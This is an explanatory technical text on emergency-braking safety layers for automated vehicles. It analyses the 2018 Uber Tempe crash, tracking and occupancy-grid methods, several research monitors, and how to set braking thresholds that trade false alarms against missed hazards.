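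Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, apply similar reasoning to a shunting locomotive. They argue that obstacle classification by machine learning is not ready for licensing, so quick driving decisions should depend on whether an obstacle is present. The locomotive's software groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and discards those with too few points. It stops the train if any remaining cluster overlaps the space the train needs to pass.

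The researchers tested this in simulation with plain cubes. The software detected small cubes reliably, but detection became intermittent as their edges approached 2 m, and with the default settings it missed 2.5 m and 3 m cubes altogether. It also stopped for an obstacle on the neighbouring track, because its map used only 27 points for 1.5 km of track and misplaced the curves. A detector that ignores classes can still fail because it groups sensor points badly or has the wrong path.

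### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, outside a crosswalk, in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself on a dry, lit road with a speed limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the car's approach from its own data.

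| Time before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Radar detects her; no predicted path |
| 5.2 s | 44.6 mph | Other | Static, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Static, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 s | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and travelling along the left lane |
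| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Static, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 s | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
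| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected her early enough, at about 350 feet (107 m), but the software failed at tracking and prediction. It used an object's earlier positions only while the object's label stayed the same. Each time her label changed, the software treated her as a new object with no history, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

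The software also predicted each object's movement from the goal it associated with the object's class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The wrong labels misled the software as much as the missing one did. Whenever it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to make a prediction, it expected her to move parallel to the car. When it changed the label to "other" at 1.5 s, it planned to pass on her right. She was walking from left to right, so this plan took the car towards where she was heading.

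A steady "pedestrian" label would not have solved the whole problem, because the system was not designed to assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's measured speed, and only while the label stayed constant.

The road dimensions in the report give a rough estimate of what a continuous track of the pedestrian would have shown. She was about 10 feet from the median kerb at the first detection and, if the car was in the middle of its lane, about 40 feet from it at impact, so she walked about 9 m in 5.6 s, or 1.6 m/s. At 3.9 s before impact, she was about 6 m from the middle of the car's lane and would take 3.8 s to get there, almost exactly when the car would arrive. The car was still 243 feet (74 m) away and could have stopped with a deceleration of about 2.7 m/s², far below emergency braking. A real tracker's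 estimate of her speed would have been noisier, but the tracker would have had several seconds to improve it.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it withheld emergency braking for one second, a period called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert her when the period began.

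Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because it feared false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Other vehicles had rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though the count does not show how many of these crashes followed needless braking.

If the hazard remained after one second, the software checked whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe. The car therefore braked least when a collision was most certain, and the one-second wait could make an avoidable collision unavoidable.

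The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could have acted as a second safety layer, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have started braking 1.4 s before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly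 before hitting it.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors and concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Her inattention does not excuse the design, however, because with the Volvo system off and the car's own braking suppressed, she was the only remaining safeguard, and her first alert came 0.2 s before impact.

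### What braking could have achieved in the last 1.2 seconds

A simple calculation from the recorded speeds separates the effect of the suppression from that of the jerk limit. It ignores the time that brakes need to build up force. At 1.2 s before impact, the car was moving at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22 m from the point of collision. With a constant deceleration a over a distance d, its speed on arrival would be

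v = √(v₀² − 2ad)

If the car had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, this gives √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) = 8.0 m/s, or 18 mph.

The jerk limit lets the deceleration rise by only 5 m/s² each second. After t seconds, the car has slowed by 2.5t² m/s and travelled 19.3t − 0.83t³ metres. It covers the 22 m in 1.22 s. By then it has slowed by only 3.7 m/s and is still travelling at 15.6 m/s, or 35 mph.

The Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road. At that rate, it would have stopped in just under 21 m.

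| Response from 1.2 s before impact | Calculated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Actual response (recorded speed) | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | Car stops |

The car travelled about 19 of the remaining 22 m during the suppression. Even immediate braking at 0.92 g after it ended would have reduced the impact speed only to about 36 mph.

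Removing the suppression alone would not have helped much either. At a jerk of 5 m/s³, the car needs 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², longer than it had. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the speed, so an impact at 35 mph has about a fifth less energy than one at 39 mph, while an impact at 18 mph has about four-fifths less. The car was already slowing gently for a planned turn, and starting from that deceleration would lower the 35 mph impact speed to about 32 mph. Even so, the jerk limit would have removed most of the benefit of braking immediately. Such a limit makes sense for comfortable driving, but in an emergency it further delays hard braking.

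Braking at 0.92 g, the car would have stopped only about 1.3 m short of her, and a delay of 0.07 s would have used up that margin. If the brakes had taken 0.2 s to respond, the car would have hit her at about 15 mph. It might also have avoided her without stopping completely, as in Volvo's simulation. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.4 s, enough time for her to walk another 0.65 m.

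### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It removed action suppression, let the system brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It also changed the tracking software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could remain on, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority.

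Uber then simulated the crash with newer software. The software recognised the pedestrian at 88 m, 4.5 s before the original impact, and started braking early enough to avoid her. The result is consistent with the rough calculation from her walking speed, but Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew which case the software had to handle.

The company reported no increase in false hard braking after it removed the suppression. That is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph, because the new tests were run on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Braking distance at 25 mph is less than a third of what it is at 45 mph, which means the car must make immediate decisions about far fewer distant or doubtful objects.

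### Tracks that survive a change of label

The most direct remedy for the Tempe failure is to store an object's motion separately from its class. The object's track holds its position, size, speed and direction, with an uncertainty for each. The class is a separate entry, preferably a set of probabilities such as 40% vehicle, 30% bicycle and 30% unknown. If the classifier changes its estimate, the software can revise its prediction of what the object will do next while keeping its earlier measurements.

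A track can also break because the detector loses the object for a moment. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated this by making the vehicle ahead disappear from the car's perception. When it vanished for more than 0.4 s and then returned, the emergency braking system treated it as newly detected. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision, compared with none when perception worked normally.

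A tracker can bridge such a gap by predicting the object's position for a short time after the last detection. If the object reappears near the predicted position, the tracker keeps its history. The tracker must increase its uncertainty about the position during the gap and eventually drop the track, or the car will brake for objects that are no longer there.

False detections can make the car brake unnecessarily. When the researchers inserted a phantom obstacle, the simulated car made an emergency stop in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 s. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car could brake hard reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%.

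This rule has the same purpose as Uber's action suppression but adds much less delay. At ten frames a second, the third frame comes 0.2 s after the first, and a car at 43 mph travels only 4 m in that time. A persistence rule also starts counting when the object first appears, whereas Uber's delay started when the software recognised the emergency, 4.4 s after the car's sensors first detected the pedestrian. A rule that counted her presence and ignored her changing label would have confirmed her as an obstacle long before she entered the car's path.

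Ganiuly and colleagues also tested a fallback that slowed the car whenever perception became unstable. It cut the collision rate in runs with a vanishing vehicle from 27.3% to 9.4% and increased average travel time by 6.8%. The researchers injected errors into a simulator at rates they chose, so these percentages do not predict crash rates on real roads. But they show that a flickering detection can justify easing off the accelerator before there is enough evidence for an emergency stop.

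### Limits on what an unknown object could do

When Uber's software treated an "other" object as static, it made the most favourable assumption possible about an object outside the car's path. A safety layer can instead calculate everywhere the object could go. If the object's speed cannot exceed v_max, then after t seconds it must be within v_max × t of its present position. Pek and Althoff's fail-safe planner uses a more detailed version of this idea, based on the areas that road users could legally reach.

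In the Tempe crash, even a modest bound on the unidentified object's speed would have raised a warning. The software first labelled the pedestrian "other" 5.2 s before impact, when she was roughly 6.5 m from the edge of the car's lane. An object that can move at 2 m/s, a brisk walk, can cover that distance in 3.2 s, so the software would have had to allow for her being in the lane when the car arrived.

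The same bound applies to harmless objects. If a litter bin stands 2 m from the path of a car that is 40 m away and travelling at 50 km/h, the bound allows the bin to move up to 5.8 m before the car arrives.

To avoid braking for every such possibility, the layer can let the car continue for as long as it could still stop, much as the fail-safe planner does. On a dry road, that gives the sensors another 1.4 s to watch the bin. The car is then 1.5 s away, and the bound on how far the bin could move has shrunk to 3 m. That is still far enough to reach the car's path, so the layer would veto the plan. If the software also accounts for the bin having stayed still and assumes it can accelerate at no more than, say, 1 m/s², the bin could travel only 1.1 m in 1.5 s, and the car may pass.

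The result depends heavily on the acceleration limit chosen for the object. A child who runs out accelerates much faster than 1 m/s², so a limit cautious enough to cover a child requires the car to slow down beside many stationary objects. The layer can use a tighter limit for an object reliably labelled "litter bin", but it keeps the wider one for an unidentified object.

### Occupancy grids

Both tracks and motion bounds require software to decide which sensor points belong to the same object. An occupancy grid avoids this step by dividing the road surface into small cells and storing the probability that each cell contains something solid.

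The software updates this probability with every scan. Suppose a lidar return from a cell is four times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. Each return then multiplies the odds of occupancy by four. If the odds start at 1 to 99, they are 64 to 99 after three returns, a probability of 39%, and 1,024 to 99 after five, or 91%. The safety layer can apply a threshold to the probabilities of the cells in the car's path without grouping the cells into objects or identifying those objects.

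This calculation treats the errors in successive scans as independent, so the grid would quickly mark a reflection as solid if it appeared in the same place every time. A basic grid also records where something is but not where it is going. A person walking across the road appears as cells filling on one side and emptying on the other, so the software has to add a velocity to each cell or link the grid to a tracker.

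Some designs extend the map into the future. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers built predictive occupancy maps from the relative position, speed and acceleration of nearby traffic. Their software compared the car's possible accelerations against the map and used the same map to trigger emergency action. Because this approach relies on a motion forecast, errors in that forecast also affect the map.

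### The Munich near-field monitor

Pan and colleagues, at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, developed a small safety layer that checks the car's planned path for any solid object. It has a small embedded computer, the authority to apply the brakes, and its own lidar, mounted low at the front of the car to detect close objects that the main lidar on the roof can miss. The main driving system sends the safety layer its planned trajectory, and the safety layer sends back warnings and brake requests.

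The monitor first works out the area that the car's body will pass through. On a tight bend, a car's outer front corner swings wider than its wheels, so a strip drawn around the wheel tracks is too narrow. The software instead moves a car-sized rectangle along the planned path and tracks all four corners. The outermost positions the corners reach on either side at each point form the edges of a corridor.

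An object in the corridor can trigger immediate braking only if it is within the car's stopping distance plus a safety buffer. At 30 km/h, the stopping distance is 6.3 m, assuming the 7.5 m/s² deceleration from the team's tests and an illustrative delay of 0.2 s.

The team compared this corridor with two simpler shapes in simulation. It placed a cylinder 0.6 m high at the outer edge of the car's path and varied the tightness of the bend and the car's speed, up to 30 km/h. A parallelogram that adapted to the car's motion detected the cylinder every time, but in 36.1% of the trials it did so too late to prevent a collision. A strip based only on the rear corners missed the cylinder in 57.7% of the trials. The full corridor always detected it early enough for the car to stop before hitting it.

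The monitor discards lidar points outside the corridor and groups the rest into objects. It ignores objects below a minimum size, and the minimum is higher for objects that appear to float above the road. It then assesses two kinds of evidence separately.

Geometric evidence is where the object is and how much of the corridor it blocks. It doesn't require a speed estimate, so it is available almost as soon as an object appears. The monitor brakes if a wide enough object stays in the emergency part of the corridor for two consecutive scans. If the object is already very close and blocks a large part of the corridor, one scan is enough.

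Temporal evidence becomes available once the tracker has a reliable estimate of the object's motion. The monitor calculates when the front of the car will reach the object and whether the object will still be in the corridor at that moment. It also calculates how long the car can wait before braking, and the ratio

required deceleration ÷ available deceleration

A ratio of 1 means the car needs all its braking power immediately. The monitor brakes if the object will remain in the way and either measure is critical for three consecutive scans.

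Sometimes neither kind of evidence is conclusive by itself. The monitor then gives each a score between 0 and 1 and combines them:

R = 1 − (1 − R_geometric)(1 − R_temporal)

The safety layer brakes if the combined score R is at least 0.89 in two consecutive scans and the object is on course to be in the corridor when the car arrives. Two scores of 0.7 give an R of 0.91, which is enough, but two scores of 0.6 give only 0.84. At ten scans a second, these confirmation rules delay braking by 0.1 to 0.2 s after the first scan that meets the condition, much less than Uber's one-second suppression.

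### How well the Munich monitor performed

The team tested the braking decision in 200,000 simulated encounters between a car travelling at 3 to 30 km/h and a small target crossing the road at 0.5 to 3 m/s. A collision counted as avoidable if an ideal system would have prevented it by braking at the first scan in which the target overlapped the corridor.

| Type of crossing | Trials | Trials with a brake command |
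|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collision | 34,663 | 26,276 (75.8%) |
| Unavoidable collision | 93,840 | About 12,400 (13%) |
| Harmless crossing | 71,497 | 799 (1.1%) |

The number for unavoidable collisions follows from the total of 39,475 brake commands that the team reports.

The monitor gave no brake command in 8,387 of the avoidable collisions, almost a quarter. The team accepted this miss rate to keep false alarms low, and expects the main driving system to deal with any pedestrian who stays visible for several scans. Relying on the main system is a weakness in a case like Tempe, where that system had detected the pedestrian for more than five seconds but predicted her movement incorrectly.

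The 75.8% figure is also a rate of detection and response, and the share of crashes avoided is probably lower. Brake commands came on average 0.35 s before the car would have hit the target without braking. The simulated brakes did nothing for the first 0.2 s and took another 0.15 s to reach full force. At 15 km/h, a car that receives the command 0.35 s before impact has 1.5 m left but needs about 2.3 m to stop. The car may still have avoided some collisions, because some commands came earlier than average and slowing down may have given the target time to clear the path.

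The late commands partly result from a design choice. After three scans, the simulation treats the track as stable, and the monitor no longer brakes on geometric evidence alone. It waits for the temporal measures to become urgent, which for a narrow target happens only when the gap is already small. If the geometric rule stayed active longer, the monitor would probably catch more of these crossings, but it would also brake for more people who were about to step clear.

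The 1.1% false alarm rate applies to a particular mix of close encounters. The number of false alarms per day would depend on how often such crossings occur, a base rate that matters when choosing the threshold.

In another 200,000 trials, the car followed a vehicle that braked. The monitor failed to respond in only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, and in all 75 the car was slowly approaching a vehicle that had stopped. The monitor also braked in four of the 18 harmless trials in this set, but 18 is far too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

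All these braking trials were simulations with one other road user at a time. The researchers gave the monitor positions and speeds with added noise instead of raw lidar data, so the trials test the braking rule but not whether the lidar and clustering software would find a real object. The team did run the corridor calculation on recorded drives around its campus, and the corridor's edges stayed aligned with the car's path.

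The corridor also limits how early the monitor can act. To prevent false alarms for parked cars and kerbs, the monitor reacts only to objects in the area that the car's body will sweep. In Tempe, it would not have reacted to the pedestrian until she entered the car's path, little more than a second before the collision. At the speeds the team designed the monitor for, a car can often stop in that time. At 43 mph, the car also needs to track her continuously and predict, while she is still in the next lane, that she will enter its path.

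### Identifying the object only when it matters

A car can also use the time before it has to brake to find out what the object is. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide when this is worth the effort. Their system, SIGMA, has a fast planner in the car and a large vision-language model on a remote server. The large model, which interprets images and text together, is better at recognising unfamiliar objects, but its answer takes time to arrive.

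SIGMA screens for objects that the onboard software may not recognise and estimates how uncertain their positions are. It then builds several plausible versions of the scene, varying what the object is and where it is, and runs the planner on each. If the resulting plans are much the same, the car does not need to ask what the object is. If they differ, SIGMA estimates how much the answer would reduce the expected cost of the trip.

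In an invented example, an object in the lane has a 60% chance of being a plastic bag and a 40% chance of being solid. Stopping carries a penalty of 6 units, hitting something solid carries a penalty of 1,000, and driving over a bag carries none. Without knowing which it is, the car should stop, because driving on has an expected penalty of 400. If the car could identify the object first, it would stop only when the object was solid, which lowers the expected penalty from 6 to 2.4. The information is worth the difference, 3.6 units. If the same object were on the verge, the car would keep driving regardless of what it was, so the information would be worth nothing.

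In tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, Chen and colleagues compared SIGMA with a system that queried the remote model at fixed intervals. SIGMA made 50% fewer unnecessary requests and raised the share of trips completed successfully by more than 6%. With moving obstacles, it shortened trips by up to 26.2%. These results measure the efficiency of the whole system and do not show how often it would miss a dangerous object. SIGMA can query the remote model only about objects that the onboard sensors have detected in some form.

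The remote answer is useful only if it arrives before the car must brake. The car that found a dark object 40 m ahead on a dry road had 1.4 s before it had to brake at 50 km/h. If the answer "plastic bag" arrives in one second, the car can drive on without braking. If the connection fails, the safety layer has to brake based only on the object's position, size and motion.

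## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed hazards

When a car reaches the last point at which it can still stop, its safety layer often has only a probability that the object ahead is dangerous. The designers have to decide in advance how high that probability must be before the car brakes. The car will keep stopping for harmless objects such as plastic bags if they set this threshold too low, and it will hit people it could have avoided if they set it too high.

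### When braking is worthwhile

Let p be the probability that the planned action would lead to avoidable harm. Let H be the harm that braking would avert if the hazard is real, and C the harm that braking would do if it is not. Braking has an expected benefit of pH and an expected cost of (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when

pH > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C/(C + H)

The threshold for braking depends only on the ratio of H, the harm from a missed hazard, to C, the harm from a false alarm. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If H is 100 times C, it is about 1%. If H is 500 times C, it is about 0.2%, so the car should brake even when the odds are almost 500 to 1 that the object is harmless.

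C includes the risk that a needless emergency stop causes another vehicle to hit the car from behind. Suppose that one needless stop in 100 causes such a crash, and that the crash does a fifth as much harm as H, the harm that braking averts in a real emergency. C is then at least 0.01 × 0.2 × H, or H/500, even before counting discomfort or delay. This part of C disappears when nobody is following, so a car that can sense the traffic behind it can then use a lower threshold.

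The rule also needs an accurate p. If the software gives each of a group of objects a 0.2% probability of being a hazard, about one in 500 of them should be a real hazard. That is hard to check, because even 5,000 such objects would include only about ten hazards. If the software produces a danger score instead of a true probability, the designers have to find the right cut-off from recorded outcomes.

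### Why most alarms can be false

The next example uses an invented base rate of one real hazard per 10,000 candidates, which are the objects and movements that the safety layer checks. The detector finds 76% of real hazards (its recall) and raises an alarm for 1.12% of harmless candidates. The last two figures are the Munich near-field monitor's simulated rates for people and objects crossing the road.

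Among a million candidates, 100 are real hazards. The detector catches 76 of them but also raises about 11,200 false alarms, so only about 0.7% of its alarms are correct.

Braking for every alarm can still be worthwhile. If H is 500 times C, the 76 correct alarms avert 38,000C of harm, while the false alarms cause 11,200C of harm. If H is 100 times C, the correct alarms avert 7,600C and the detector does more harm than good. The harm averted equals the harm caused when H is about 147 times C.

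In their own simulation, Pan and colleagues report that 97% of the monitor's alarms were correct, excluding unavoidable collisions. The rules were the same, but nearly a third of the remaining crossings were real hazards. A high share of correct alarms in a test with so many hazards is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the alarms would be in ordinary driving. At one candidate a minute, the detector in the example would brake needlessly about every 90 minutes, while the car would meet a real hazard about once in a week of non-stop driving.

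A good primary planner increases the share of the safety layer's alarms that are false. If the planner already brakes for 99 of every 100 real hazards, only about one in a million of the candidates left for the layer is real. If the detector's error rates stay the same, only about one in 15,000 of its alarms will be correct.

How often a safety layer brakes also depends on the type of road. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) ran a deliberately simple automatic emergency braking (AEB) program on drone recordings of real traffic. With the same settings everywhere, the program produced 169 usable brake events in 602 km of driving at intersections, 14 in 20,776 km at highway exits and none in 35,961 km on highways. These counts include both justified and unjustified braking,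 but they show that a false-alarm rate per kilometre means little without a description of the roads.

Researchers disagree about what makes an alarm false. Betschinske and Peters found definitions based on what users expect, on how dangerous the situation is, and on whether a collision would have followed without braking. The formula requires the last definition, because C and H depend on what would have happened. Human reviewers can misjudge this, for example by approving of braking for a nonexistent object because the scene looked dangerous for another reason.

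### The trade-off curve

A detector usually combines its evidence into a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. For each possible threshold, engineers can plot the share of real hazards that trigger an alarm against the share of harmless candidates that do. The resulting line is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Lowering the threshold moves the detector along the curve towards more detections and more false alarms.

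Suppose that harmless candidates have an average score of 0 and real hazards an average of 3, and that both groups' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A better sensor separates the groups further, raising the hazards' average to 4. The last two columns of the table give the original sensor's net benefit per million candidates, in units of C, when one candidate in 10,000 is a real hazard.

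| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Detection rate, better sensor | Net benefit, H = 500C | Net benefit, H = 100C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93% | 99% | −20,100 | −57,500 |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 84% | 98% | 19,300 | −14,300 |
| 2.3 | 1.1% | 76% | 96% | 27,200 | −3,100 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 69% | 93% | 28,400 | 700 |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 50% | 84% | 23,700 | 3,700 |

The row for 2.3 closely matches the detector in the base-rate example. That detector did more harm than good when H was 100 times C because its threshold was too low. With a threshold of 3.0, the same sensor is useful, although it misses half the hazards. Only the better sensor detects more hazards without raising more false alarms.

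The best threshold is the point where the next few detections are no longer worth the false alarms that come with them. If π is the base rate, this happens where the slope of the curve, the gain in detection rate divided by the gain in false-alarm rate, equals

(C/H) × (1 − π)/π

With π = 1/10,000, the required slope is about 20 when H is 500 times C, and the best threshold in this model is 2.5. When H is 100 times C, the required slope is about 100 and the best threshold is just over 3.0.

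The weakest alarms can do more harm than good even when alarms are worthwhile on average. At a threshold of 2.3, 0.7% of alarms are right, well above the 0.2% that the formula requires when H is 500 times C. But the strongest alarms raise that average, and a candidate that scores exactly 2.3 has only a 0.11% chance of being a real hazard.

### Dual Stress: a signal from inside the planner

Better sensors can shift the curve, and so can better use of existing data. In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) built an alarm from numbers that certain planners already calculate. Every 0.05 s, the controller in their simulated car looks for the motion over the next 1.1 s that has the lowest penalty score while keeping a required distance from every obstacle.

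The solution includes a multiplier for each distance constraint. The multiplier measures how much the cost would fall if that constraint were slightly looser. In the simplest case, when a car drives straight at an obstacle, the multiplier is the amount by which the acceleration that suits the trip exceeds the highest safe acceleration. Dual stress, a weighted sum of these multipliers, is high when the controller has to change its plan a lot to avoid a collision.

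A controlled test showed how stress differs from distance. In six pairs of runs, another car cut in along exactly the same path relative to the test car, so the distances between them were the same. The stress stayed at zero when the neighbouring lane was open, but rose to about 14 and set off the alarm when a third car blocked that lane, which was the test car's escape route.

The team compared this alarm with 15 detectors based on predicted clearance, time to collision and required braking. They used 500 scenarios to set the thresholds, allowing each detector to react to at most 10% of the harmless cases. They then kept the thresholds fixed for 2,000 new scenarios, each with six cars crossing the test car's path. In 309 of these, the test car had a crash that braking could initially have prevented. A warning counted only if it came at least 0.1 s before the last moment for braking.

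| Which alarm came in time | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Both | 128 |
| Dual stress only | 85 |
| The 15 other detectors only | 18 |
| Neither | 78 |

Dual stress caught 69% of the brakeable collisions, against 47% for the other detectors combined. The team repeated the 85 runs that only dual stress had caught, with full braking from the alarm onward, and the car avoided the collision in 82 of them. The team has not yet tested braking at other moments in these runs, so it is unclear how much of this success depends on the alarm's timing.

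Chahine and colleagues call the alarms "late but selective". The stress alarm works best together with a distance-based warning. Dual stress caught more collisions when the car needed less than about 0.45 s of warning before the last moment to brake. At about half a second the two methods performed equally well, and the other detectors were better at warning of threats visible from far away. In a test with a single crossing car, the stress alarm gave no useful advance warning once that car moved faster than about 2 m/s, while the distance-based warning came about 4 s ahead.

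The 10% limit on false alarms is far too loose for emergency braking in normal traffic. With one real hazard in 10,000 candidates, a detector with 69% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would raise about 1,450 false alarms for each correct one, so H would have to be more than 1,450 times C. The test car was a simulated one-tenth-scale model with direct access to the positions of the other cars, which drove at constant speeds. The results suggest that dual stress can shift the curve, but not that these thresholds would suit a road car.

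### Confirmation uses up distance

A detector can also shift the trade-off curve between false alarms and missed hazards with a persistence rule, which removes many false alarms by waiting for repeated detections. But at 20 m/s (72 km/h), each 0.1 s of waiting leaves the car 2 m less room to stop.

On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car at that speed needs about 29 m to brake to a stop. If it has exactly that distance left and waits, it will hit a stationary obstacle at the following speeds:

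| Delay | Distance used | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2 m | 19 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 6 m | 33 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 42 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | 60 km/h |

Whether another scan is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms it removes. One example is the detector with 76 correct alarms and 11,200 false ones, assuming that H is 500C and harm is proportional to impact energy. If every real hazard appears at the last moment, waiting an extra 0.1 s for the scan loses about 7% of the benefit of braking, or 2,600C. The wait is worthwhile if the scan removes half the false alarms, which saves 5,600C. If it removes only a fifth, it saves about 2,200C, so the car should brake at once.

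Many hazards appear well before the car has to brake, so confirming them does not delay braking. Betschinske and Peters' program predicts collisions up to 5 s ahead, but a prediction must persist for more than 0.3 s before the program can brake. If the object has been visible for several seconds, this check is finished long before braking is due. If a person steps out from behind a van, the car travels 6 m during the same 0.3 s. The Munich monitor therefore shortens its confirmation when an object is already very close.

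Even so, when that monitor commanded braking for a crossing, the car was on average only 0.05 s from the last moment at which full braking could still prevent the collision. Another scan would have taken 0.1 s. In Chahine and colleagues' simulation, delaying every measurement by 0.1 s raised the number of brakeable collisions from 309 to 969.

### Acting earlier with a milder response

The threshold depends on the action it triggers. Gentle braking for a harmless object is a minor annoyance and gives the driver behind plenty of time to react. C is therefore much lower for gentle braking than for an emergency stop, and the car can brake gently on weaker evidence.

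Set the cost of a needless emergency stop at 1 and the harm it averts in a real emergency at 500. Suppose that slowing gently costs 0.02 when it is needless and averts 150 when the hazard is real. The threshold for slowing is

0.02/(0.02 + 150) = 0.013%

which is about one-fifteenth of the threshold for an emergency stop when that is the only option.

The gentler option also raises the threshold for hard braking from 0.20% to 0.28%, because the designer now has to compare hard braking with slowing instead of with doing nothing. Compared with slowing, hard braking does 0.98 more harm when it is needless and averts 350 more when the hazard is real. The car therefore drives on below 0.013%, slows between 0.013% and 0.28%, and brakes hard above 0.28%.

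Betschinske and Peters' program brakes in two steps based on time to collision, the time left before impact if everyone continues as predicted. It brakes partially below 1.6 s and fully below 0.6 s, thresholds taken from an early commercial system from 2009. At 20 m/s, full braking begins 12 m from a stationary obstacle. On a dry road, full braking alone would reduce the impact speed only to about 15 m/s. If the car has already braked at 3 m/s² from 32 m away, the impact speed is about 11.5 m/s, and the impact energy is 44% lower than with full braking alone.

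Slowing early also gives the sensors more time before the last moment when the car can brake safely. But even a mild response needs a threshold, because a car that slowed for every litter bin would take much longer on every trip and annoy the drivers behind it.

### What false alarms have cost

When a car brakes for no visible reason, drivers call it phantom braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has investigated it in Tesla and Honda cars.

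| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Reports | Reported crashes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | About 25,900 | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without action |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | Raised to an engineering analysis in April 2024 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Passport, 2019–2023 | About 295,000 | 475 | 3 | Raised to an engineering analysis in January 2025 |

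An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA can seek a recall. The Tesla case involved cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, while the Honda cases involve automatic emergency braking.

According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the Teslas typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The agency identified no collisions and judged the demonstrated hazard low, but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

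Arithmetic shows why these events rarely caused a crash. If a car slows by 20 mph over three seconds, a vehicle that continues behind it at a steady speed ends up about 13 m closer. At 65 mph, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 29 m, so they still have to react but have some time to do so. A driver following at half that distance would have almost no time to react.

Some of the Tesla data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and NHTSA counted only 45 incidents in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Complaint numbers are an imperfect measure because they also rose around publicity about a recall and the investigation itself. The problem also led to lawsuits, including an Australian class action covering about 10,000 vehicles, described in The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes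 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* (2026).

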